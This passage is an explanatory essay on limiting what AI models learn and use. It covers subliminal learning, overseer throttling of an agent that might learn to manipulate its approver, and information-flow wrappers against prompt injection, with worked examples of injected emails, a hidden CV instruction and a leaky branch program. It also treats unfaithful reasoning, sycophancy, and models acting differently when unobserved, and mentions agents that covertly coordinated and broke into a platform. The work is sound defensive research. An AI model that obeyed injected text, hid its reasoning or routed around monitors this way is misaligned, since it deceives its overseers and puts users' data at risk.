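The student sometimes picks up the teacher's focus on cats, even though the numbers contain no reference to them. One student answered with enthusiastic wordplay about cats. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Other researchers found it in a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Cloud and colleagues did not see it when the teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers shift the student's parameters in a direction that matters only for models like the teacher, rather than containing a message that any reader could decode.

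The title of the 2026 follow-up attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and adjusting a small number of added ones. If this is right, subliminal learning is a side effect of one training method and not a general property of language models. This may be difficult to check for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how it trains customized versions. Even a side effect of LoRA would be a practical problem, because LoRA is widely used.

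The experiment is a reason to consider where data came from, as well as what it contains, when specifying what a model may depend on. Searching the numbers for references to cats would have found nothing, but a label recording that they came from a model with the trait would have been enough to exclude them. Excluding data on that basis would also remove a lot of harmless data.

### Limits on what an agent may compute

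In the cases so far, the model learned from data that somebody could have removed. A more capable system might need very little data, because it can work out facts that nobody told it. Removing data doesn't limit how well it can reason from the data that remains. Ordinary measures of information don't account for the computing this reasoning takes. For example, the product of two large prime numbers completely determines them, so in Shannon's sense anyone who has the product already has all the information about the primes, even though finding them may take more computing power than anyone has.

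TsviBT (2016), in *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty*, defines a measure that takes the effort of reasoning into account. Imagine a good but limited predictor P, and a list K of the results of computations so far. The predictor gives a probability to each possible result of a computation Y that it hasn't carried out. The *logical information* that another computation X provides about Y is how much these probabilities change when X's result x joins the list, from

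$$P(Y\mid K)\quad\text{to}\quad P(Y\mid K\cup\{X=x\}).$$

TsviBT's example uses two unrelated and difficult computations, X and Y, that each give 0 or 1. A third, Z, gives 1 if their results differ and 0 if they match. By the usual measure, learning Y gives no information about Z, just as a coin flip alone gave no information about the secret-keeping AI's message. But a predictor with limited computing power that knows Y has only X left to work out and can spend all its effort on that, so its probability for the correct value of Z might rise from 50% to, say, 80%.

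Logical information suggests a way to keep an agent ignorant. Suppose we want an agent to find a cure for a disease without learning how to manipulate the person who approves its plans. The agent must ask an overseer before running any computation, and the overseer allows it only if the result would not make the approver's reactions much easier to predict. If the overseer is at least as good at prediction as the agent, anything that would help the agent predict the approver should also help the overseer, who would notice and refuse.

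TsviBT concluded that this kind of throttling doesn't work, and there are several reasons to agree.

*Refusals are informative.* The agent learns that the result of a computation has something to do with the person if the overseer refuses it, and that it probably doesn't if the overseer approves it. The agent could therefore use a series of requests to learn about the protected subject.

*Harmless results can become informative later.* In TsviBT's example, Y and Z each give little help with X alone, but together they determine it. If Z is already on the list, the overseer has to refuse Y, even though Y is harmless by itself. The overseer also needs more time to read the list as it grows. With more time to think, it may discover that results it approved long ago help to predict the person, and the agent already has those results.

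*The overseer can know too much.* TsviBT notes that if the predictor is good enough to work out Y by itself, no result can change its probabilities, so it will judge every result uninformative. An overseer that already understood the person perfectly would approve every request. The overseer must predict at least as well as the agent but still have something to learn from the computations it is supposed to block.

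An agent doing useful work learns what people want. A cure, for example, is only useful if somebody will accept it, so an agent looking for an acceptable plan has to learn about the person who would accept it. If the overseer forbids any computation that makes that person's approval easier to predict, the agent can't look for a good plan. But an exception for such searches would also let the agent look for plans that win approval by deception.

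Even a perfect overseer might guard against the wrong thing, because a simple program with a lot of data on human behavior could find manipulative messages without building a detailed model of a person. An approved computation could also contain another capable agent, which might look for gaps in the overseer's predictions. The overseer would then have to predict what a more capable system will do, and its advantage over the original agent might not help.

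### Narrow secrets and broad subjects

These objections are strongest for a subject like human psychology, which is connected to nearly everything an assistant does. They are much weaker for a long random password:

| Objection | Long random password | How people react |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can compute what nobody told it | Only if it has something that depends on the password and can try enough guesses | Yes, given enough general knowledge |
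| Refusals are informative | Only if they depend on the password's value | Yes |
| Approved results become informative later | Only if they depend on the password | Yes |
| The overseer can know too much | No, if nobody gives it the password | Yes |
| Useful work reveals the secret | Rarely | Nearly always |

Thinking harder doesn't help anyone guess a number chosen at random. An agent that has the hash of a password can check guesses against it, but the search may take too long to finish. A three-digit door code has only 1,000 possible values, while a random 64-bit key has about 18 billion billion.

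Even here, refusals can reveal the code. Ten yes-or-no replies can identify one of 1,000 codes if each reply rules out about half of the remaining codes. The designers can prevent this by having the overseer refuse every computation that uses the code, whatever the code is. The agent then learns which computations use the code, but nothing about the code itself.

A narrow secret isn't always this well isolated. One patient's diagnosis is a single fact, but it affects prescriptions, appointments and absences from work. Deleting the diagnosis leaves these clues, and an agent that manages the patient's calendar needs some of them. The objection about useful work applies when the agent has to schedule treatment, but not when it books a flight, which it can do without considering the patient's health. How much else depends on the fact matters more than how small the fact is, which is also why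 Hobson wanted the secret-keeping AI to protect a random number.

Filtering training data also works better for some broad subjects than for others. A model can't deduce the outcome of a biological experiment from general principles unless it understands the biology extremely well, so filtering out reports of experiments may keep even a strong reasoner ignorant for some time. Filtering is less effective for computer security, because a model that understands programs can look for flaws in the code in front of it even if its developers have removed every article about hacking. To prevent this, they would probably have to remove much of what makes it good at programming.

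## Whether limits can be enforced around a language model

An assistant that schedules a patient's treatment has to read the diagnosis, but it doesn't need to be able to email it to the patient's employer. When designers can't withhold information from a model, they can surround the model with ordinary software, called a wrapper. The wrapper controls what reaches the model and intercepts its tool calls, which are requests to run functions such as "read email" or "send money".

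The approach treats the model as untrusted. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that conventional security relies on a small trusted part of the system that behaves the same way every time. A model trained never to do something will still do it with some probability. If it refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the 1% it accepts.

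Asking the model to enforce its own limits is also risky because the attacker often writes part of the text that the model is judging. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested a strict written procedure that told an agent when to ask for consent before sharing personal facts. Earlier attacks had extracted 1.9–3.0% of the protected items. Three new attacks, which made the disclosure harder to recognize, extracted 43.8–75.6%.

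### Two policies

Wrappers have to deal with secrets leaking to people who shouldn't have them and with prompt injection, in which a model obeys text it was only supposed to read. For example, an email might contain an instruction to forward the user's private messages to a stranger.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a label with two parts, the set of people who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. They then state two policies:

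- *Confidentiality.* A tool call may send data only to people who are all allowed to read it.
- *Consequential actions.* An important tool call may go ahead only if everything that influenced it is trusted.

When an agent combines data, the labels combine too. If R is the set of permitted readers and t is the level of trust, the rule is

$$(R_1,t_1)\sqcup(R_2,t_2)=(R_1\cap R_2,\ \min(t_1,t_2)).$$

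Only people who may read both sources may read a result that combines them, and that result is only as trustworthy as the less trustworthy source. The confidentiality policy doesn't prevent an injection, but it stops a hijacked agent from sending data to people who aren't allowed to read it. The agent could still delete files or make a payment, which is why the second policy is needed.

### One request, step by step

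Suppose Maya tells her agent to read Tom's latest email and send him the file he asks for. Tom works at another company, and his email asks for the budget, which only Maya and her colleague Lee may read. The model's context is everything in its conversation so far, and the wrapper updates the context's label at each step:

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterward |
|---|---|---|
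| Maya makes the request | anyone, trusted | anyone, trusted |
| The agent reads Tom's email | Maya and Tom, untrusted | Maya and Tom, untrusted |
| The agent finds and opens the budget | Maya and Lee, trusted | Maya only, untrusted |
| The agent tries to send the budget to Tom | – | the wrapper blocks the call |

The last call violates both policies. Tom isn't among the permitted readers, and his untrusted email influenced the choice of file. If he had asked for a meeting agenda that he is allowed to read, the call would have passed the first policy but failed the second. The wrapper can't distinguish a harmless email from a malicious one, so it would stop the agent from doing what Maya asked.

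### Four ways to let useful work through

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before any model reads untrusted data. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe how it works. For Maya's request, the steps would be roughly:

1. A planning model reads only the request and writes a short program: get the email, extract the name of the file, find the file and send it to Tom.
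2. An interpreter runs the program. When it needs the name of the file, a second, quarantined model reads the email and returns the name. This model can't call tools.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against the policy of each tool before calling it.

Tom's email can't add a payment to the program or change the recipient. It still determines which file the program sends, so the checks in step 3 remain necessary.

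Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, lets the planning model keep making decisions as results come in. If a result would make the label of the model's context more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. This way, the model can forward three emails to a colleague without reading them. If the next step depends on what the emails say, the planning model can have a quarantined model answer a narrow question, such as whether any of them requests a meeting. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so designers may choose to let it influence an important action.

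Girrens and Wang's SPA checks the entire plan before any tool runs. The planning model gets one attempt per request and writes the plan in a restricted language with only six kinds of step. The checker examines both branches of every condition. SPA also keeps labels from one request to the next. If an agent saves an invoice on Monday and the user says "pay the invoice" on Tuesday, the account number on it is still labeled untrusted. The planning model receives a description of the saved invoice but not its contents.

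The fourth system, described in *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), is designed to recover after a blocked call. Its wrapper works out what label the context would have after each proposed call. If the call would break a policy, the wrapper refuses it and lists the permitted ways to proceed. One is to read the untrusted data in a disposable copy of the conversation, which can return only values of a fixed form, such as a number or a choice from a list. Another is to get one-off approval for that exact call.

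| System and model | Test | Tasks completed without label checks | With checks | Successful attacks with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 (rerun by Garby and colleagues) | AgentDojo, banking | 67% | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 61% | 50% | 0 |
| SPA, GPT-5.4 nano | AgentDojo | 53% | 29% | 0 of 949 |
| APPA, three models | Bench-Corp | 90–92.5% | 88–90% | 0 of 600 |

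AgentDojo has 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office software, with attacks hidden in the data. Bench-Corp has 20 longer office scenarios. The FIDES figures for completed tasks are averages over AgentDojo's four environments. AgentDojo's scoring counted three attacks on FIDES as successful, but Costa and colleagues judged that they hadn't really succeeded. The systems were tested with different models and attacks, so the table can't be used to rank them.

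Results showing zero successful attacks are less impressive than they look, because few of the attacks succeed even without label checks. Only four of the 949 attacks on SPA succeeded without them. Adding the checks stopped those four but cut the share of completed tasks by 24 percentage points, mostly because SPA rejected plans that used outside data in important actions. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking test need a tool that a sensible plan would never include, so fixing the plan in advance defeats most of them without any labels. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because recent models resist its attacks even with no defense. The better argument for label checks is that they also apply to attacks nobody has thought of yet.

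Some of these researchers also have a commercial interest. Costa and colleagues work at Microsoft, whose software for building agents includes FIDES's methods. The corresponding author of *APPA* lists an address at the company Archestra. Kravchenko and colleagues report that two versions of FIDES completed only 36–46% of Bench-Corp's tasks and let 26–35% of attacks through. However, they wrote the policies for those versions themselves, and acknowledge that the policies omitted several rules that Bench-Corp tests.

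### What the LLMbda calculus proves

FIDES's confidentiality guarantee is weaker than noninterference. It covers data that an agent copies or transforms, but not what the agent's choices reveal. If a patient's agent books a clinic visit only when a test is positive, the booking reveals the result even if it contains nothing from the test. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because noninterference would in effect forbid an agent from calling any tool with publicly visible effects after calling one that might read a secret.

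CaMeL does track some choices, but Garby and colleagues found that it misses programs of this kind:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("stranger", "rich!")
```

If the balance is high, the third line sets `tmp` to false and labels it secret. The program then skips the assignment in the fourth line, so `rich` keeps its public label even though its value reveals that the balance is high, and the email goes out. Monitors that follow a single run have long had this problem, because they can't observe the branch the program didn't take.

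Garby and colleagues' alternative is the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value and the conversation with the model carry labels. The program stops if it tries to write to a public conversation as a result of a choice that depends on a secret.

They prove a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including code that the model writes while the agent is running. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that a program finishes with visible result q under two different values of a secret. The theorem says that some function ω satisfies

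$$\mu(q)\le\omega(q),\quad \nu(q)\le\omega(q)\ \text{ for every } q,\qquad \sum_q\omega(q)\le 1.$$

If the program always finishes, the probability of each visible result must be the same for both values of the secret. If the program may stop early or run forever, the secret can affect whether it finishes, but the probability of not finishing limits how much the probabilities of visible results can differ. For example, if the program fails to finish 2% of the time under either value, the probability of any visible result can differ by at most 2 percentage points.

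That small leak can add up if something outside the language restarts the program. CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the part that tracks labels, so an attacker could in principle learn one bit from each attempt and eventually the whole secret. The theorem covers retries only if the retry loop is also written in the language.

The proof holds even if the model is dishonest or incompetent, or if an attacker chooses every word it writes. But it assumes that someone has labeled the data sources correctly, and a real system also needs the right checks on every sensitive tool. A computer has checked the proofs, and they apply to the same interpreter that runs the agent.

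The language allows one kind of exception, endorsement, which marks untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing data can't cause a secret to leak. Endorsement can still let an attacker influence an important action.

Garby and colleagues built an agent in this language and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of them, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on, although there were only 16 different tasks and the margins of error are wide. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement the agent refuses such payments but completes fewer tasks, 62.5% instead of 75% with one model and 54% instead of 65% with another.

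### Label creep

After Maya's agent has opened the budget, it can't even send Tom a message saying "I'll get back to you". The model has read a file that Tom isn't allowed to see, and the wrapper can't determine whether the file influenced the message, so it has to treat everything the model writes from then on as secret. This label creep makes run-time labels impractical for many ordinary programs, and it is worse for language models because anything in the context can influence every later word.

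In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how far splitting work among several agents can limit the spread of secret labels. They randomly generated tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls, without using language models, and measured the share of calls that ended up with a secret label. Labels spread less when there were more agents, when one agent handled most of the sensitive tools, and when agents could contact each other directly. In one test with five agents, sending everything through a coordinator raised the share by about 5 percentage points compared with the best possible arrangement.

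Splitting the work among agents gives the wrapper more to monitor, because it has to watch every link between them. If all the agents can contact each other, five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Even the best arrangement didn't stop labels from spreading, because later steps often need the results of sensitive steps. Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need safe ways to remove labels.

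### What the remedies give up

*Isolation* keeps the planning model's label low by showing it less data. This works well when the plan doesn't depend on the hidden data, but Costa and colleagues found that the plan did depend on it in about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks. A malicious email could still manipulate the quarantined model into returning an empty summary or a false answer in a permitted form. Even narrow answers can together carry a lot of information if the planning model queries the quarantined model many times.

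*Declassification by a second model* can't guarantee that no protected information leaks, because the final decision is a model's judgment. In FlowSeal, proposed by Shim and colleagues, a program intercepts every attempt to write or share something and, where necessary, has a separate model check whether the proposed text reveals any of the protected records. The agent can't skip this check, and the separate model isn't given the conversation, so an attacker can't argue with it directly. FlowSeal reduced leaks to between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items in all tests, and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. However, the tests excluded prompt injection. *GIF (2026)* also uses a model for the final decision, but first estimates how much the labeled words influenced the output.

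*Recovery after a block* makes the agent less independent. In Maya's case, a disposable copy of the conversation could read Tom's email and return only a choice from a list of files. If Tom chose the budget, the wrapper would still refuse to send it until someone with the authority approved that exact message. Recovery seems to account for most of APPA's usefulness. With one model, removing the suggested ways to proceed cut task success on Bench-Corp from 88% to 35%, and removing the disposable copies cut it to 56.5%.

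A person who has to approve many messages may stop reading them, and if another model gives the approvals, its mistakes can leak information. Discarding a copy of the conversation doesn't undo actions already taken outside it, such as sending an email. Approving a message also doesn't control what happens to it later. For example, *Agent libOS* (2026) ties each release to a particular recipient and text, but can't stop the recipient from passing the text on.

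### Using only what the reader may see

Labels don't have to rise if the model never receives anything its users may not read. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, consider a writing assistant for people working on a shared document. Some of them know about a confidential project and others don't. For a dataset D and a group of users U, let D_U be the items that everyone in the group may see. The assistant f, answering a question x, satisfies noninterference if

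$$D_U=D'_U\ \Rightarrow\ \Pr[f(x,D,U)\in S]=\Pr[f(x,D',U)\in S]$$

for every set S of possible answers. Changing documents that the group can't see must leave the probabilities of all answers the same.

One way to do this is to train a separate model for each group, using only what that group may see. This quickly becomes impractical, because 20 employees can form more than a million groups, and a company would have to retrain models whenever someone changed jobs. The other way is retrieval, in which a single model trained on public data looks up documents as it answers. The search covers only documents that everyone in the group may see, so when someone loses access to a file, the next answer leaves it out. In tests on two collections of scientific articles, Wutschitz and colleagues found that retrieval gave the most useful results.

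The assistant can't use a document if any member of the group isn't allowed to see it, so the assistant may be of little help to large groups. The method also depends on accurate access lists, which many companies probably don't have. It doesn't help enforce the second policy, because a document that everyone is allowed to read can still contain malicious instructions.

### Proving that the wrapper works

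Designs like these are only as reliable as the code that enforces them. Garby and colleagues noticed, for example, that CaMeL's interpreter treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into a longer piece of text. A proof can rule out such mistakes, but only if it covers the right property. Even if someone proves that no input can make a wrapper crash with a memory error, the wrapper could still email the budget to Tom. Ruling that out requires a proof of noninterference or a similar limit on where data can go.

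A proof also covers only the channels it models. Gregory and colleagues mention a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents communicated through shared channels and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A wrapper that checked every email would not have detected messages that agents left for each other elsewhere.

### What to permit

Someone still has to write the policy. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent may get a different task every minute. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 of a software project, saying that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change while untrusted text from the page is still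 in the agent's context.

A model could infer the policy from the request, but requests are often vague. If it also read the rest of the context, an attacker's text could influence the policy meant to restrict that text. The wrapper would then enforce the wrong policy, even if it worked as designed. The payments the agent made by following instructions in a tampered file show a similar problem. The user had told the agent to obey the file, and the labels did not distinguish the attacker's instructions from the ones the user expected.

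The wrapper also can't control how a model uses data it is allowed to read. Even if a bank proves that its wrapper never passes an applicant's group to the lending model, the model may infer the group from the applicant's letter and refuse the loan because of it. The wrapper would not detect this, because the letter is a permitted input and a refusal is a permitted output.

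## Whether limits can be tested and enforced inside a trained model

An auditor who can run a bank's model many times can look for loan refusals caused by the applicant's group, which a wrapper can't detect. The auditor submits pairs of applications that are identical except for the group and counts the pairs that receive different decisions. This tests noninterference one pair at a time.

### What paired prompts can show

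Suppose the auditor tries 3,000 pairs and no decision changes. If a share p of all such pairs would get different decisions, the chance of finding none among n randomly chosen pairs is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

When p is 0.1% and n is 3,000, this is about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. A lender that handles a million applications a year could still decide 1,000 of them differently because of the applicant's group. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million pairs.

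Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same application may give different decisions. The auditor should run some applications twice without changes to see how often this happens. Counting changed decisions is better than comparing loan approval rates, because opposite changes can cancel out in the rates.

The 0.1% limit holds only for applications like those in the sample, and a model's bias can grow when the prompt changes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés under names that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to interview the person. The prompts told the models not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, four open models' interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points.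 When the prompt also included a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when the details were about Meta. Whenever a bias appeared, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

These figures are averages over four instructions, which ranged from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The gap disappeared when the commercial models reasoned before answering, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An auditor who had tested only the simple version would have approved all of these models.

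A paired test also covers only the clue the auditor changes. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college or a mostly white one of similar standing. The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges, a preference that a test changing only names would have missed.

An instruction to ignore something has to mention it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a topic was easier to detect in a model's internal states when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt never mentioned it. The instruction therefore didn't remove the topic from those states, though this doesn't prove that the topic affected the answer.

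### Why a model's stated reasons don't settle the matter

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this reasoning would be much easier than running thousands of pairs, but it can omit factors that affected the decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either one.

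Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found the same problem in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. By December 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, frontier models increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning and could better control what their reasoning showed.

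If a model writes that it is rejecting someone because of their race, that is still good evidence of a violation. If it doesn't mention race, that is only weak evidence that there was no violation. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable on difficult problems, where the model needs the written steps to reach an answer. A model can judge a résumé without writing out any steps and then produce a plausible justification.

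### Erasing a concept from internal states

Developers with access to a model's internals can try to remove the protected variable there. A model represents the text or image it is processing as long lists of numbers, called embeddings or internal states. Concept erasure edits these numbers so that later steps can't recover a chosen fact from them. Unlike unlearning, it doesn't have to change the model's parameters.

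The best-known method is LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023). It protects against linear readers. A linear reader multiplies each number in an embedding x by a fixed weight, adds up the results and bases its prediction on the total. LEACE edits the embeddings so that their average is the same for both groups:

$$\mathbb{E}[x\mid A]=\mathbb{E}[x\mid B].$$

Every weighted sum then has the same average in both groups as well. Belrose and colleagues prove that a linear reader trained with any of the usual measures of error can do no better than make the same prediction for everyone. The edit has three steps:

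1. Rescale the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction.
2. Find the direction in which the group averages differ, and move every embedding to the overall average along it.
3. Undo the rescaling.

Of all the linear edits that make the averages equal, this one changes the embeddings least.

A nonlinear reader can combine the numbers in other ways. Suppose that each embedding has only two numbers, and these four cases are equally common:

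| Group | First number | Second number | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Both numbers average zero in both groups, so LEACE would change nothing. But multiplying them identifies the group every time, and a neural network can learn to do this. The secret-keeping AI hid its password from a test of independence in the same way, by combining each bit with a coin flip. Even the linear guarantee applies only to average error, so someone who picks a cut-off by hand can still notice that a sum of 2 always means group A.

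He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from four image models' embeddings of celebrity photographs. They then trained linear classifiers and small neural networks to recover the erased attributes. On new photographs, the linear classifiers scored 0.54 to 0.55, while the neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

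Equalizing the overall averages can also leave, or even create, differences between people who are otherwise alike. In a collection of chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied, about 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. So a linear reader that detects collapsed lungs will give images with tubes higher scores on average. To make the averages equal, LEACE has to lower the scores of collapsed lungs with tubes relative to those without. Someone who knows the diagnosis can then use the difference in scores to guess who had a tube, and therefore who had been treated.

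The edit also cut the linear reader's score for detecting collapsed lungs from 0.91 to 0.73. When He and colleagues instead made the averages equal within each diagnosis, the score was 0.87 and the tubes were about as hard to detect as before. Choosing between the two edits is like choosing between demographic parity and equal error rates.

Retraining a later step can bring back some of the bias that erasure removed. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the embeddings of short biographies and had a classifier predict each person's profession. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier identified the right profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158.

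Nonlinear erasure has had some success. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three additional types of reader predicted gender from edited biographies at most 3.1 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the more common gender. This doesn't rule out a better reader. Belrose and colleagues suspect that protecting against every nonlinear reader is usually infeasible without destroying useful information, partly because an embedding could hold the fact in encrypted form.

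### Editing internal states during a hiring decision

Concept erasure doesn't have to defeat every possible reader to be useful. It only has to stop the rest of the model from using the fact. Karvonen and Marks tested this on the four open models in their hiring experiment. They ran each model on invented scenarios about Black and white people and averaged its internal states for each group. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction u of length 1. They then edited every internal state v at every layer of the model:

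$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u.$$

Here v · u is the state's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If those averages were −3 and 5, every state would move to 1 along this direction and stay the same in all others. The researchers did the same for gender.

The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when a college was the only clue to race, even though the directions came from scenarios that signaled race in other ways, so it seems to have affected something more general than the model's response to names. It also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

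This works much better than the instructions did, but it is not noninterference. The share of decisions that changed could be larger than the 1-point gap. The experiments covered only two racial groups and two genders, and left out detailed job descriptions. The method also requires access to a model's internal states, which a company that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

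Consistency training is meant to stop the model itself from depending on the protected variable. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. They wrote a second version of each multiple-choice question, in which the user says they like a wrong answer. The protected variable is the user's opinion, and the model should answer as if it were absent.

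They tried two methods. In *output training*, the model answers the plain question and then learns to give the same answer to the version with the opinion. In *internal training*, it learns to have nearly the same internal states on both versions, but only for the text after the opinion, where the two versions match word for word. Neither method requires anyone to write correct answers.

The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer that the user had suggested:

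| Model | Before | After output training | After internal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

General knowledge changed little. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from another model, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, worked much worse. Gemini then gave in to the user more often than before, and its score on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 66%.

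The training achieved only part of what is possible. Irpan and colleagues also took Gemma 2 2B's internal states when given the plain question and copied them over its states while it read the version with the opinion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with at most 64% after training.

In the model where Irpan and colleagues checked, training on outputs pushed the internal states for prompts with and without the cue further apart. A model can therefore learn to give the same answer to both prompts while still processing them differently, and its answers might diverge again on unfamiliar questions.

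Consistency training also assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. If it doesn't, the training will make it behave badly with or without the cue. Developers also have to know which cues are irrelevant. A user's favorite answer to an arithmetic problem should make no difference, but a user's mention of a nut allergy should change a recipe. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might learn to ignore too much, and their tests were not exhaustive.

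### Measuring how much of a passage reaches the output

A wrapper usually has to assume that everything a model reads influences everything it writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls separating these influences inside the model an open research challenge. Geometric Information Flow, the method in *GIF*, is an attempt to estimate these influences.

The method considers what would happen if someone added a small random nudge U to the numbers that represent a passage. If the nudge hardly affects the probabilities of the model's next word Y, the output reveals little about the passage. The quantity of interest is the mutual information I(U; Y). This is too hard to calculate for a large model, so the method approximates it by

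$$\mathrm{GIF}(\tau)=\tfrac12\sum_i\log_2(1+\tau\lambda_i),$$

where τ is the size of the nudge (its variance) and λᵢ is how sensitive the output is to a nudge in direction i. A direction with τλᵢ equal to 3 adds 1 bit, and a direction that has no effect adds nothing.

In one example, an employer tells a hiring assistant to recommend only candidates with at least five years of relevant experience. A candidate with two years of experience hides text in their CV telling the assistant to recommend them at a salary of $200,000, and the assistant does so. The method attributes 82 bits of flow to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's instructions and 16 to everything else. Some influence from a CV is appropriate, so a person or another model still has to judge whether a given flow breaks a rule.

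The method comes with a computer-checked proof that it is *locally sound*:

$$I(U;Y)\le \mathrm{GIF}(\tau)+o(\tau)\quad\text{as }\tau\to 0.$$

The last term is an error that shrinks faster than τ, so for very small nudges the score underestimates the flow by at most a negligible amount. But replacing one word with another is usually a large change. Suppose a model refuses loans to everyone over 60, and an applicant is 40. Nudging the representation of "40" slightly may have almost no effect, so the score would be close to zero, but replacing "40" with "65" would flip the decision. Noninterference concerns replacements like this one, so a low score doesn't establish it.

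The score may still work well for flagging violations. In tests on agents, researchers checked whether the words it ranked highest were malicious instructions or private facts that the test had marked in advance. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, this check averaged 0.80 to 0.91 at telling runs with a violation from runs without one, depending on how many words they checked. When GPT-5.5 ranked the words instead, the result was 0.73 to 0.87, at about nine times the cost. Geometric Information Flow was less reliable for leaks of private facts than for malicious instructions.

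A model with 0.6 billion parameters could also stand in for one 200 times larger with almost no loss of accuracy. This means the method needs little compute, and it may let people use the method on models whose internal states they can't see. But the proof then covers only the small model, not the larger one that makes the decisions.

### Behaving the same when nobody is watching

AI companies also want their models to behave the same whether or not the models think someone is observing them. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently "regardless of whether it is being tested or observed". If a model behaved well only when it expected an audit, even a thorough audit would be poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

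A model can react to being observed only if it detects or guesses that it is. In practice, the protected variable is therefore the model's belief about whether it is being observed, which an auditor cannot edit like a field in a form. The auditor could add "This is a test" to one prompt in each pair, but that also changes what the model should do. For example, a model may be acting sensibly if it deletes records from a test database, where this is harmless, but refuses to delete a hospital's records.

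The auditor could instead keep the task the same and add only a statement that nobody will read the record of what the model does. This separates the effect of being observed from the effect of being in a test. But the model may not believe the statement. If it suspects an audit with or without the statement, it will behave the same way in both cases, and the auditor will find no difference even if the model would act differently when sure that nobody was watching. Reading the model's reasoning can't rule this out, because the model may have a suspicion it doesn't mention.

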